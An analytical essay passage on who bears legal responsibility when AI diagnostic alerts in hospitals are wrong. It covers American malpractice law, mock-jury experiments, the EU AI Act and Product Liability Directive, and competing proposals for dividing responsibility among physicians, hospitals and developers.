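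The standard of care can also change. HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expected reliance on AI to become a defence "well before" physicians became liable for rejecting it, partly because American courts usually protect a physician who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession. Once enough cardiologists act on AI readings, this rule would usually protect both the physicians who do the same and the many who still wait. Stanford HAI (2024) suggests that failing to adopt new tools could eventually count against a health care organisation, since older decision support helped to prevent injuries and malpractice claims.

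### Alerts and opening times as evidence

A phone alert can leave a record of when the software sent it, when someone opened it and what that person tapped. The evaluators of Streams used such records to measure how quickly specialists opened alerts. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings on the stored images. In an American lawsuit, the patient's lawyers can demand relevant records before trial, so they may get both the alert records and the stored findings.

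The app's log records when a physician opened and closed a warning, but not why she closed it. Suppose the app sent a warning at 2:10 a.m., the physician opened it at 2:31 and closed it four seconds later, and the next tracing was at 3:40. The patient's lawyer will argue that the physician ignored a heart attack for over an hour, but she may have closed the warning because she was already looking at the tracing. Some doctors at Grady dismissed potassium alerts for a similar reason, because they had the chart open. A record that the phone received an alert proves even less, because the physician may have left the phone in another room.

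A short note by the physician is better evidence of independent review than a record of when she opened the software's warning. If she wrote "pain gone, repeat tracing unchanged, cardiologist agrees", jurors can see that she considered the warning and had reasons for overriding it.

The record can also mislead jurors because they already know how the case ended. They see the one alert that was right and may never hear about the false ones that night. In Mello's hypothetical case in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, software scans each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25%. If the predictions are accurate, three out of four patients at exactly that risk don't have sepsis. The nurse's lawyer would want jurors to know this. To show how the software performed on that ward, the hospital would need to have kept records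 of both true and false alerts, and to know which version and threshold were in use that day.

### Few decided cases

No court appears to have published a decision on whether a physician was negligent for following or overriding a diagnostic AI. Guha and Mello, two legal scholars at Stanford, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software. According to Stanford Medicine, they had to include conventional software and cases outside health care because AI had rarely appeared in legal decisions.

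Real cases are still scarce, which Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) give as one reason for using invented ones in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Patients may already have sued, though. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, most malpractice claims settle out of the public record, and those that reach court take years.

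### Experiments on treatment advice

Even a settlement depends on what both sides think a jury would do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested Price and colleagues' scenarios on a representative sample of American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 milligrams, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the advice was wrong if the physician had accepted it and right if the physician had rejected it.

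Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. About a third of those who finished the survey failed comprehension checks and were excluded, leaving 1,356. Including them did not change the findings. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 248 German physicians.

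| What the physician did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Followed advice to give the non-standard dose | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Rejected non-standard advice and gave the standard dose | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Rejected standard advice and gave the non-standard dose | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Participants gave physicians some credit both for standard care and for following the AI. This conflicts with the legal scheme, in which a physician is safe from liability when rejecting unusual advice and giving the standard dose, but not when following the advice. In 2020, the public rated the physician who followed the unusual advice slightly higher than the one who rejected it. By 2023, the difference was not statistically significant.

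The physician who gave the standard dose might never face a real jury, because a judge can end the case in her favour before trial if nobody can seriously dispute that she followed the standard of care. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from the judge and discuss the case together, none of which happens in an online survey.

The German results matter because courts there usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. German physicians rated following unusual AI advice as highly as following standard advice. However, they came from four academic hospitals, and Tacconelli and colleagues recruited fewer physicians than they had hoped. The scenario concerned a planned treatment, so it provides little evidence of how people would judge an urgent diagnosis.

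### Experiments on a missed bleed

An experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, more closely resembles the case of the missed heart attack. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

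The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. In the brain-bleed case, the share who sided with the patient was:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. He says those who learn that it makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

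In the table for the missed heart attack, the physician who waits is probably safe from liability whether the app told her to wait or to call the team. Bernstein's participants would presumably judge her more harshly if the app had told her to call. The two judgments differ because Price and colleagues assume that everyone knows what the standard of care is. With a missed bleed, the dispute is whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, and participants seem to have treated the AI's finding as evidence that the radiologist should have.

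If software flagged a problem that a physician missed, that can be weak evidence of negligence. Software that flagged every scan would find every bleed, but this would prove nothing about the radiologist's care. A heart tracing may also contain a pattern that a network can detect and most physicians can't. Jurors need to know how often the software's alerts are false and whether physicians can see what it detected.

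*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, in which the AI again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. Only 74 of 140 (53%) did when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Participants seem to have rewarded visible effort, since she made the same mistake in both versions and had an extra chance to avoid it when she read the scan twice.

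Unlike a radiologist, who can arrange to read a scan before looking at the AI's result, a physician who gets an alert on her phone usually can't make her own assessment before seeing it. Her position will therefore more often resemble that of the radiologist who read the scan once.

Fear of a lawsuit may therefore push physicians to agree with any positive result. Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that patients would suffer the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and that everyone would pay for them. Most alerts for a rare condition are false, so a physician who never overrode one would order many needless tests.

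### Claims against an American hospital

Radiologists disagree about who should be liable for an AI error. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. An American patient can sue the hospital and the developer as well as the physician, but each claim faces different obstacles.

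A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees at work. Most nurses are employees, but many physicians are independent contractors. If the physician is a contractor, the patient typically has to show that the hospital presented her as its own and that he relied on this. Either way, the claim requires that someone was negligent. If the physician met the standard of care by waiting for the troponin result, this claim against the hospital fails along with the claim against her.

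The patient can instead argue that the hospital itself was careless. Most American courts expect hospitals to check a physician's competence before letting her practise there, and a lawyer could argue that they should check software similarly. Courts are less likely to require a hospital to supervise everything the software produces. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court left open how far a hospital must investigate devices chosen by its physicians. It worried that hospitals might merely repeat the FDA's work with much less data.

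This worry is less convincing for alerts, because their accuracy depends on local patients and settings. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, and a hospital could find the right one only by using its own data. Price and Cohen (*Locating Liability for Medical AI*, 2023) say that such variation makes traditional legal doctrines hard to apply. They would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries, unless the developer kept secret the information a hospital needed to adapt and monitor the software.

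The patient's best argument may be about what the hospital changed when it bought the software. In Mello's hypothetical case, nurses used to screen every patient for sepsis at the start of each shift. If a hospital drops this check and the software misses a case the nurses would have caught, the patient can blame the hospital's decision without criticising any nurse or physician.

### Claims against the developer

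A patient can sue a developer for negligence but must prove that the developer was careless. Under strict product liability, the patient does not have to prove carelessness but must show that a defective product caused the injury. The defect may be a flaw in the design or a missing warning, for example if the developer tested a network almost entirely on men and did not disclose this.

American courts have mostly been reluctant to apply strict liability to health care software. They have tended to treat it as a service, partly because it only gives recommendations and the physician decides. Instructions that make the physician responsible for the diagnosis therefore protect the developer too. If a neurologist relies on the absence of a stroke alert, for example, Viz.ai can point out that its software was not meant to rule out a clot.

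Federal law also blocks some claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, protects a device maker from many state-law claims about safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis flag on the same basis, so that clearance probably wouldn't block a claim. Viz.ai's first stroke software and Queen of Hearts went through De Novo review, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether that protects the maker. Software that isn't legally a device gets no such protection.

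Even without these barriers, the patient has to prove causation. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that an AI-assisted decision can involve developers, data providers, hospitals and clinicians, and that it may be unclear whether the software or someone's use of it caused the injury.

It is harder to prove that a delay in treatment caused harm when earlier treatment has only a small benefit. Suppose 70 of 100 patients recover well after late treatment, and 80 would have recovered well after prompt treatment. Of the 30 who did badly, 10 would have recovered well with prompt treatment. The chance that the delay caused any one patient's bad outcome is therefore about 33%, and a civil claim normally requires more than 50%. All 30 could lose their claims, although the delay harmed 10 of them. Some states instead let patients claim for the lost chance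 of recovery itself.

### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers and hospitals before anyone is injured. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic AI falls into this group. A fixed rule written entirely by people, such as the NHS kidney rule, generally doesn't count as AI under the Act.

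Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

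Article 26 covers the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally. This is normally the hospital, although a physician in private practice could be a deployer herself. The deployer must:

- follow the instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
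- monitor the system, and stop using it and inform the provider if it may present a risk;
- keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties put more of the burden on the organisation than a rule telling the physician to be careful would. If a hospital assigns oversight of sepsis alerts to one doctor who is covering four wards, a lawyer could argue that it has not given her the necessary support. But Article 14 doesn't specify how much time a person needs to oversee an urgent alert. The Pakistani experiment with trained physicians suggests that being aware of automation bias gives only limited protection against it.

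None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for certain uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

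The Act provides for fines but gives an injured patient no right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI under fault-based rules, but withdrew it in 2025. A claim against a physician or hospital therefore still depends on each country's law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Claims against developers will change sooner. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An app already on sale by then stays under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

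The Directive explicitly makes software a product, whether it runs on a phone or on a remote server, which settles the question that has troubled American courts. It covers both AI and software that follows fixed rules. The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning. If its purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to do so.

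A patient can seldom find out how a network works, so the Directive helps with evidence. Once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of injury;
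- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury.

If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some countries may exclude this defence.

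At first, the mandatory safety requirements for an AI device will come mainly from the EU's medical device rules. From August 2028, breaching the design duties in Article 14 could also support a presumption that the device is defective.

### The same heart attack in Europe

Suppose the man with chest pain is in a German hospital in 2027, and the app is new enough for the Directive to apply. The app advises waiting, the physician waits, and the patient's artery turns out to be blocked. One miss doesn't prove a defect. If the developer said the app finds 90% of blocked arteries, people should expect it to miss 10%.

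He gets a court order for the test data, which show that the app finds only 60% of blockages in patients under 55. The developer knew this and did not warn anyone. Of every 40 blockages the app misses in this group, it would have found 30 if it had worked as promised. So there is a 75% chance that the app missed his blockage because of the shortfall, which is strong evidence for his claim.

The patient still has to link his injury to the delay. In the earlier calculation, there was only a one-in-three chance that the delay had harmed a patient who did badly after late treatment. Under the Directive, a court could presume the link, because damage to the heart muscle is a typical result of a missed blockage. The developer could then use the same calculation to rebut the presumption.

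The physician may have been careless too, perhaps by failing to repeat the tracing. Under the Directive, this doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, although national law may let the developer recover part of the money from her or the hospital. In the United States, one of the main reasons developers have been spared strict liability is that the physician makes the final decision.

If the app correctly advised calling the team and the physician waited, the Directive gives the patient little help, because the app wasn't defective. The patient would have to sue the physician or the hospital under German law, and a court-appointed expert would probably assess whether waiting was reasonable. If the app wrongly advised calling the team and the angiogram injured the patient, he could sue the developer. But he would have to show that the app raised false alarms more often than people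 were entitled to expect, since every such app raises some.

Under the Directive, a hospital can count as a manufacturer if it develops software for its own wards, as the San Diego hospitals' university did with COMPOSER, or if it substantially modifies a product it bought, but not if it only uses the app. Choosing an alert threshold within the range the developer allows probably isn't a substantial modification, so a patient harmed by a badly chosen threshold would usually have to prove that the hospital was at fault.

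## Proposals for dividing responsibility for AI-supported diagnosis

Courts decide who pays after an injury, but medical associations, academics and investors have proposed who should be responsible for an AI-supported diagnosis in the first place. Their proposals differ mainly in how much of the diagnosis they leave to the physician.

Suppose a man of 66 on a surgical ward has pneumonia three days after a knee replacement. At 2 a.m. his heart rate rises and his oxygen saturation falls. Software combines these readings with his blood results and sends a message to the on-call physician's phone that wrongly suggests a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The usual treatment for an embolism is a blood thinner, which can cause serious bleeding so soon after surgery.

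| Proposal | Who makes the diagnosis | Who answers if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The physician keeps the diagnosis | Physician | Physician |
| Responsibility follows control | Physician, helped by software | Whoever controlled the cause of the error |
| AI diagnoses, the physician treats | Software | Presumably the hospital or developer, but the physician answers for giving the drug |
| AI works alone | Software | Presumably the hospital or developer |

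### The physician keeps the diagnosis

The American Medical Association (AMA) represents physicians and medical students. In June 2026, its delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. The AMA wants physician oversight wherever AI is used in patient care. The opinion article *Beyond the Exam* goes further and proposes reserving some clinical decisions for people, however capable the software becomes.

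The AMA's other documents are less strict. *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) reports that the June resolution also asks the association to study how autonomous systems might be regulated and licensed. In August, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society listed five lasting responsibilities of physicians, which the society gives as preserving trust, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. The list does not name diagnosis. The document's aim, as quoted by TechTarget, is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

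The case for leaving diagnosis to physicians can be put in five steps:

1. A wrong diagnosis can harm a patient, so somebody has to answer for it.
2. Software can't answer for anything, because it has no licence to lose and can't be sorry.
3. A person can answer for a decision only if she made it.
4. The physician has the training to diagnose and can examine the patient.
5. The physician should therefore make the diagnosis, and software should only assist.

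*Beyond the Exam* defends the second step, arguing that an AI system may perform like a physician without being accountable like one. The third step is the weak one, because someone else could answer for a diagnosis made by software. Similarly, a senior physician may answer for a diagnosis that a trainee made while the senior physician was asleep, and a hospital generally answers for its nurses' negligence.

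A defender of the AMA's position could reply that the senior physician knows the trainee, chose what to leave to him and can question him in the morning. A hospital can get some of this control over software by testing the product and monitoring the results. So the reply is a good argument for supervision, but it doesn't show that a physician has to make every diagnosis herself.

The other serious objection is that physicians sometimes worsen the results of good software by overriding correct outputs, as the experiments on physicians found. However, alerts reduced deaths in both the Saudi sepsis trial and the Taiwanese ECG trial, which left the diagnosis to clinicians. Neither trial tested software acting alone, so they show that physicians can use alerts well, but not that patients need physicians to have the final say.

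### Responsibility follows control

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework on liability for clinical AI. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026: *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026: *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

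Two weeks earlier, the AMA had released a framework for agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. It offers a more precise test, reported by Kallur, in which accountability depends on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The framework also says that AI's clinical authority should be "earned through evidence", which is hard to reconcile with a permanent rule that AI may only assist.

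A separate proposal, the Pillay Framework, covers the same three parties and spells out what each should answer for. Becker's Hospital Review gives these duties:

| Developer | Health system | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Design choices | Careful purchasing | Appropriate use |
| Integrity of the training data | Local testing | Checking in proportion to the risk |
| Claims about performance | Governance and cybersecurity | A note when relying on or overriding the AI |
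| Known limitations | Fit with existing work | |
| Disclosure of updates | Staff training | |

The argument for dividing responsibility by control is that people deserve blame only for what they could have prevented, and that blaming them gives them a reason to prevent it next time. If the physician gives the man with pneumonia a blood thinner and he bleeds, the explanation could be any of these:

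| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The developer tested the software on few surgical patients and did not say so | Developer |
| The hospital lowered the alert threshold without testing the change | Hospital |
| The hospital never connected the software to the X-ray reports | Hospital |
| The physician had the X-ray report open and did not read it | Physician |
| The two illnesses looked alike, and everyone acted reasonably | Nobody |

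The patient doesn't know which row applies, so he may have to pursue three parties who all blame one another. Under the first proposal, he would know whom to claim against. Lawmakers could let him claim the full amount from any party at fault, and that party could then recover a share from the others. He would still get nothing in the last case, as he does today when his physician has met the standard of care.

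Contracts can also undo this division of responsibility. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. If a hospital has made this promise to a developer, the hospital pays even when a court holds the developer liable. Bruce reports that the AMA's framework targets such clauses in vendors' contracts.

Some hospitals may not be able to do their share. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the law professor Glenn Cohen says that some hospitals can't afford to evaluate and monitor AI. He was discussing recommendations from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, which leave most of this work to individual facilities. A hospital that can't check a tool could decline to use it, but its patients might be those who would benefit most from it. In England, for example, stroke software seemed most useful in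 hospitals without specialist radiologists available. Hospitals could share the cost of testing, although each would still need to check the alert threshold on its own patients.

### The AMA's interest in liability

The AMA's members would benefit from rules that limit physicians' liability. In a survey by the AMA (2026), physicians ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory actions that would make them trust AI and use it more. The association has campaigned on liability for years. A federal rule required physicians and hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024) supports the ban on discrimination but says the association "strongly opposed" creating new liability for physicians who use AI.

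The AMA's interest in the outcome doesn't make its argument wrong, and the principle of control would also protect nurses and small clinics. A better test is whether the AMA applies the principle when it works against physicians.

On 9 November 2026, AMA delegates adopted a policy that seems to fail this test. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will seek laws protecting physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, rather than the physician, to be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient.

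The second demand fits the principle of control well if the physician could not have noticed the defect. The first fits it badly, because the physician controls the decision to follow a recommendation more than any other part of the process. If the message about the man with the knee replacement had been right and the physician had closed it without reading it, a law that protected every refusal would protect her too, and the patient would suffer the consequences of her carelessness.

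The AMA could answer that without protection, physicians will follow alerts they think are wrong because they fear how a jury would judge an override. The experiments with mock jurors suggest this fear is reasonable. But a narrower law would address it by protecting physicians who considered the recommendation and had a reason for rejecting it. Such a law would mostly restate the existing standard of care, though it might reassure physicians who don't trust juries to apply it.

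### AI diagnoses, the physician decides on treatment

In a 2026 article in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Parsons and Rodman propose a division in which AI may make the diagnosis and the physician is responsible for the treatment decision.

There is a good argument for dividing responsibility there. Whether the man has a clot is a question of fact, which software can in principle answer better than a person. Whether to give him a blood thinner also depends on how much risk he will accept, what he hopes to get back to doing and whether he would rather wait for a scan. Someone has to discuss this with him and take responsibility for the choice.

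The trouble is that a diagnosis is rarely certain, and how certain it needs to be depends on the treatment. Pauker and Kassirer worked out a simple rule for this in the 1970s. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment does more good than harm on average if

pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H/(B + H)

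Suppose a blood thinner saves 12 of every 100 patients with a clot from death or serious harm, and causes equally serious bleeding in 3 of every 100 patients without one. The physician should treat if the probability of a clot is above 3/15, or 20%. For a patient who has just had surgery, the drug might instead harm 8 in 100, which raises the threshold to 8/20, or 40%. If the software estimates a 30% probability for both patients, the physician should give the drug to the first but not to the second, at least until a scan shows whether the second has a clot.

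Whoever chose the probability at which the software reports "pulmonary embolism" for both patients has therefore already made part of the treatment decision. The software could instead report the probability and leave the threshold to the physician and the patient. The physician would then be truly responsible for the treatment decision.

The physician would still depend on a number she can't check. If the software reports 30% for surgical patients whose true probability is 10%, she may send many of them for scans they don't need. If the true probability is 60%, she will withhold a drug they should have. In either case, she would be responsible for a treatment decision that went wrong because of somebody else's diagnosis.

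Physicians also learn what is wrong with a patient by treating him. For example, they reconsider a diagnosis of suspected sepsis if antibiotics don't help. Even the decision to scan for a clot has risks, since the dye can harm people with weak kidneys. The proposal works best where a quick, reliable test can confirm the software's diagnosis before treatment starts. It works badly in cases where treatment can't wait, and those are the cases where an alert on a phone is most useful.

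### AI alone

The most radical proposal comes from a viewpoint published in *JAMA* in August 2026. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania's Department of Medical Ethics and Health Policy wrote it with Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. According to TechTarget, they claim that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians in the cognitive parts of medicine, whether or not the physicians use AI. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly, while physicians who rely on it may lose their skills. They predict that AI will probably be ready for real cognitive tasks in "maybe many" workflows by 2030.

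Two of the authors have a commercial interest in this being true. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides online care with the help of AI. Vinod Khosla founded Khosla Ventures, which has invested in OpenAI. Their claims need independent support, and some have it.

A 2026 study in *Nature* tested an AI system called MIRA on 311 cases with simulated patient records. Its diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for physicians. If both figures cover all 311 cases, MIRA diagnosed 30 more cases correctly than the physicians did (273 versus 243), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Models have also outscored physicians on written cases in other experiments.

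A simulated record, like a written case, contains only what its designers put there. On a ward, somebody has to notice that a patient's cough is new before software can use that fact. The result therefore supports a claim about reasoning from a record, but is weaker evidence about who should be responsible for a patient.

Overall accuracy also hides how serious the errors were, so MIRA's 38 could be more dangerous than the physicians' 68, or much less.

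Many of the human-AI teams in earlier experiments did not beat the software, which supports the claim that physicians with AI do worse than AI alone. However, the gap depends on how physicians and the software work together, and it was small in Everett's trial. If better training or design can close it, removing the physician would bring little benefit, and the diagnosis would lack whatever she would have noticed at the bedside.

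The prediction about lost skills is more speculative. In the AMA's survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about skill loss, but the survey did not measure their skills, and the main study of actual performance was a weak before-and-after comparison. Even if the prediction is right, it also counts against relying on AI alone. Hospitals that did so would have fewer people able to take over when the AI fails, so they would need to keep some physicians in practice.

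AI-only diagnosis has one advantage over the other proposals for dividing responsibility, which is that the developer can't blame a physician for failing to catch the software's mistakes. A hospital or company that offered it could accept liability for every negligent error and insure against it. *Beyond the Exam* would object that compensation is only one part of accountability, because a patient may also want someone to explain what happened and change how things are done. Hospital staff could do this, but only if they can reconstruct what the software did. If a company wants its software to work alone but won't accept liability for it, the company is asking patients to bear the risk instead.

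### Blame without control

All proposals that keep a physician involved face a criticism that began outside medicine. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described what she called the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators had to make sense of a failing automated system under great pressure.

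Lawton and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine in 2024, arguing that clinicians could become "liability sinks". When AI makes a recommendation and a clinician signs it off, her role may shrink to a quick check that the output makes sense. She has little control over the output and little understanding of how the software reached it, but the law may still treat the decision as hers. They add that this could make it harder for clinicians to cope after an error, and could take attention away from the patient's preferences.

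Blame and liability overlap, but they can fall on different people. A hospital may pay the whole claim for the man who bled, while colleagues and newspapers blame the physician. Insurance would cover most of the cost of a lawsuit against her, but it would not protect her from an investigation or from her own belief that she should have known.

The criticism is strongest when the physician's approval is a formality. If the hospital expects her to confirm each diagnosis within a minute, and her phone shows only the words "probable pulmonary embolism", her confirmation adds almost nothing to the patient's safety. It does give the hospital someone to blame, and it weakens the developer's reason to fix the software, since someone else is held responsible for its errors.

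So far this is more a warning than a finding, because court decisions are still lacking and nobody knows how often physicians will be held liable for software errors. Physicians also shouldn't escape blame just because software was involved. A physician who had the X-ray report open and ten minutes to read it had the control that Elish's operators lacked.

### When it is fair to hold the physician responsible

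It is easier to choose between these proposals for a particular alert than for medicine as a whole. A physician can fairly be held responsible for an AI-supported diagnosis if she had enough time, enough information, real authority to reject the AI's advice, and a workload that let her use them.

The physician needs enough time to check whatever the hospital expects her to check. Examining a patient, listening to his chest and reading his X-ray might take ten minutes. She shouldn't be held responsible for the developer's testing, which she can't check on a night shift. The hospital can measure how long the bedside check takes on its own wards instead of assuming that physicians have time for it.

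The physician needs the data behind the output, an indication of the software's confidence in it, and a warning if something important is missing. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* reports that, under the association's June policy, physicians may need the sources of the evidence and a grade for its quality. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) argues that it is difficult to hold clinicians accountable for hidden defects if they can't see how confident the system is. The physician also needs all this information on the mobile device where she reads the alert, since an explanation on a distant desktop computer is of little use to her.

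A rule that lets physicians override the software isn't enough if the hospital discourages them from doing so. Accepting a diagnosis might take one tap while rejecting it requires a written paragraph, and managers might count overrides against physicians. Errors fell after Penda pressed its clinicians in Nairobi to resolve red alerts, but the same pressure would do harm if the alerts were often wrong. A hospital could reduce this risk by reviewing a sample of accepted alerts as well as rejected ones.

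Physicians also have more authority if they help choose the software. In the AMA's survey, 85% wanted to be consulted or directly involved. According to an Axios report relayed in Vesti.ru's *в США медики требуют защитить их от судебных исков за ошибки ИИ*, the AMA would also hold institutions liable if they require staff to use AI. That seems right if a physician has no way to refuse, but if a hospital only requires her to read an alert, she still makes the decision.

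A physician may have time to check any one alert but not all the alerts that arrive in a night. Suppose she spends seven hours of a ten-hour shift on other patients and routine work. That leaves three hours, enough for 18 ten-minute checks. If the software sends 40 alerts, 22 will go unchecked however hard she works. If four of the 40 are correct and the messages don't show which, she will miss about two of them on average.

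Whoever decided how many alerts to send and how many physicians to employ is responsible for those decisions. The hospital could have worked out whether its physicians could handle the alerts before switching the software on. It could then have raised the alert threshold, sent alerts to a nurse first or hired another physician. If it can't do any of these, it could let the software order a low-risk test by itself (A3 on Liu and Liu's scale) and openly take responsibility for the result.

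Physicians have always had to make decisions in emergencies with too little time and information. They remain responsible for those decisions, but the standard of care already makes allowance for the circumstances. The physician called to the man with the knee replacement still has to go to him, or send someone, if he may be in danger, but she isn't obliged to find a software fault that nobody gave her the means to find.

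Physicians could also use these conditions as an excuse, since almost every night shift is busy. A physician who cites one should be able to point to something specific, such as the 22 other alerts or the X-ray report that the phone didn't show. She should also have told the hospital if the problem was regular. The mistake was hers if she had ten quiet minutes, had the report on her screen and was free to disagree, but confirmed the clot without looking.
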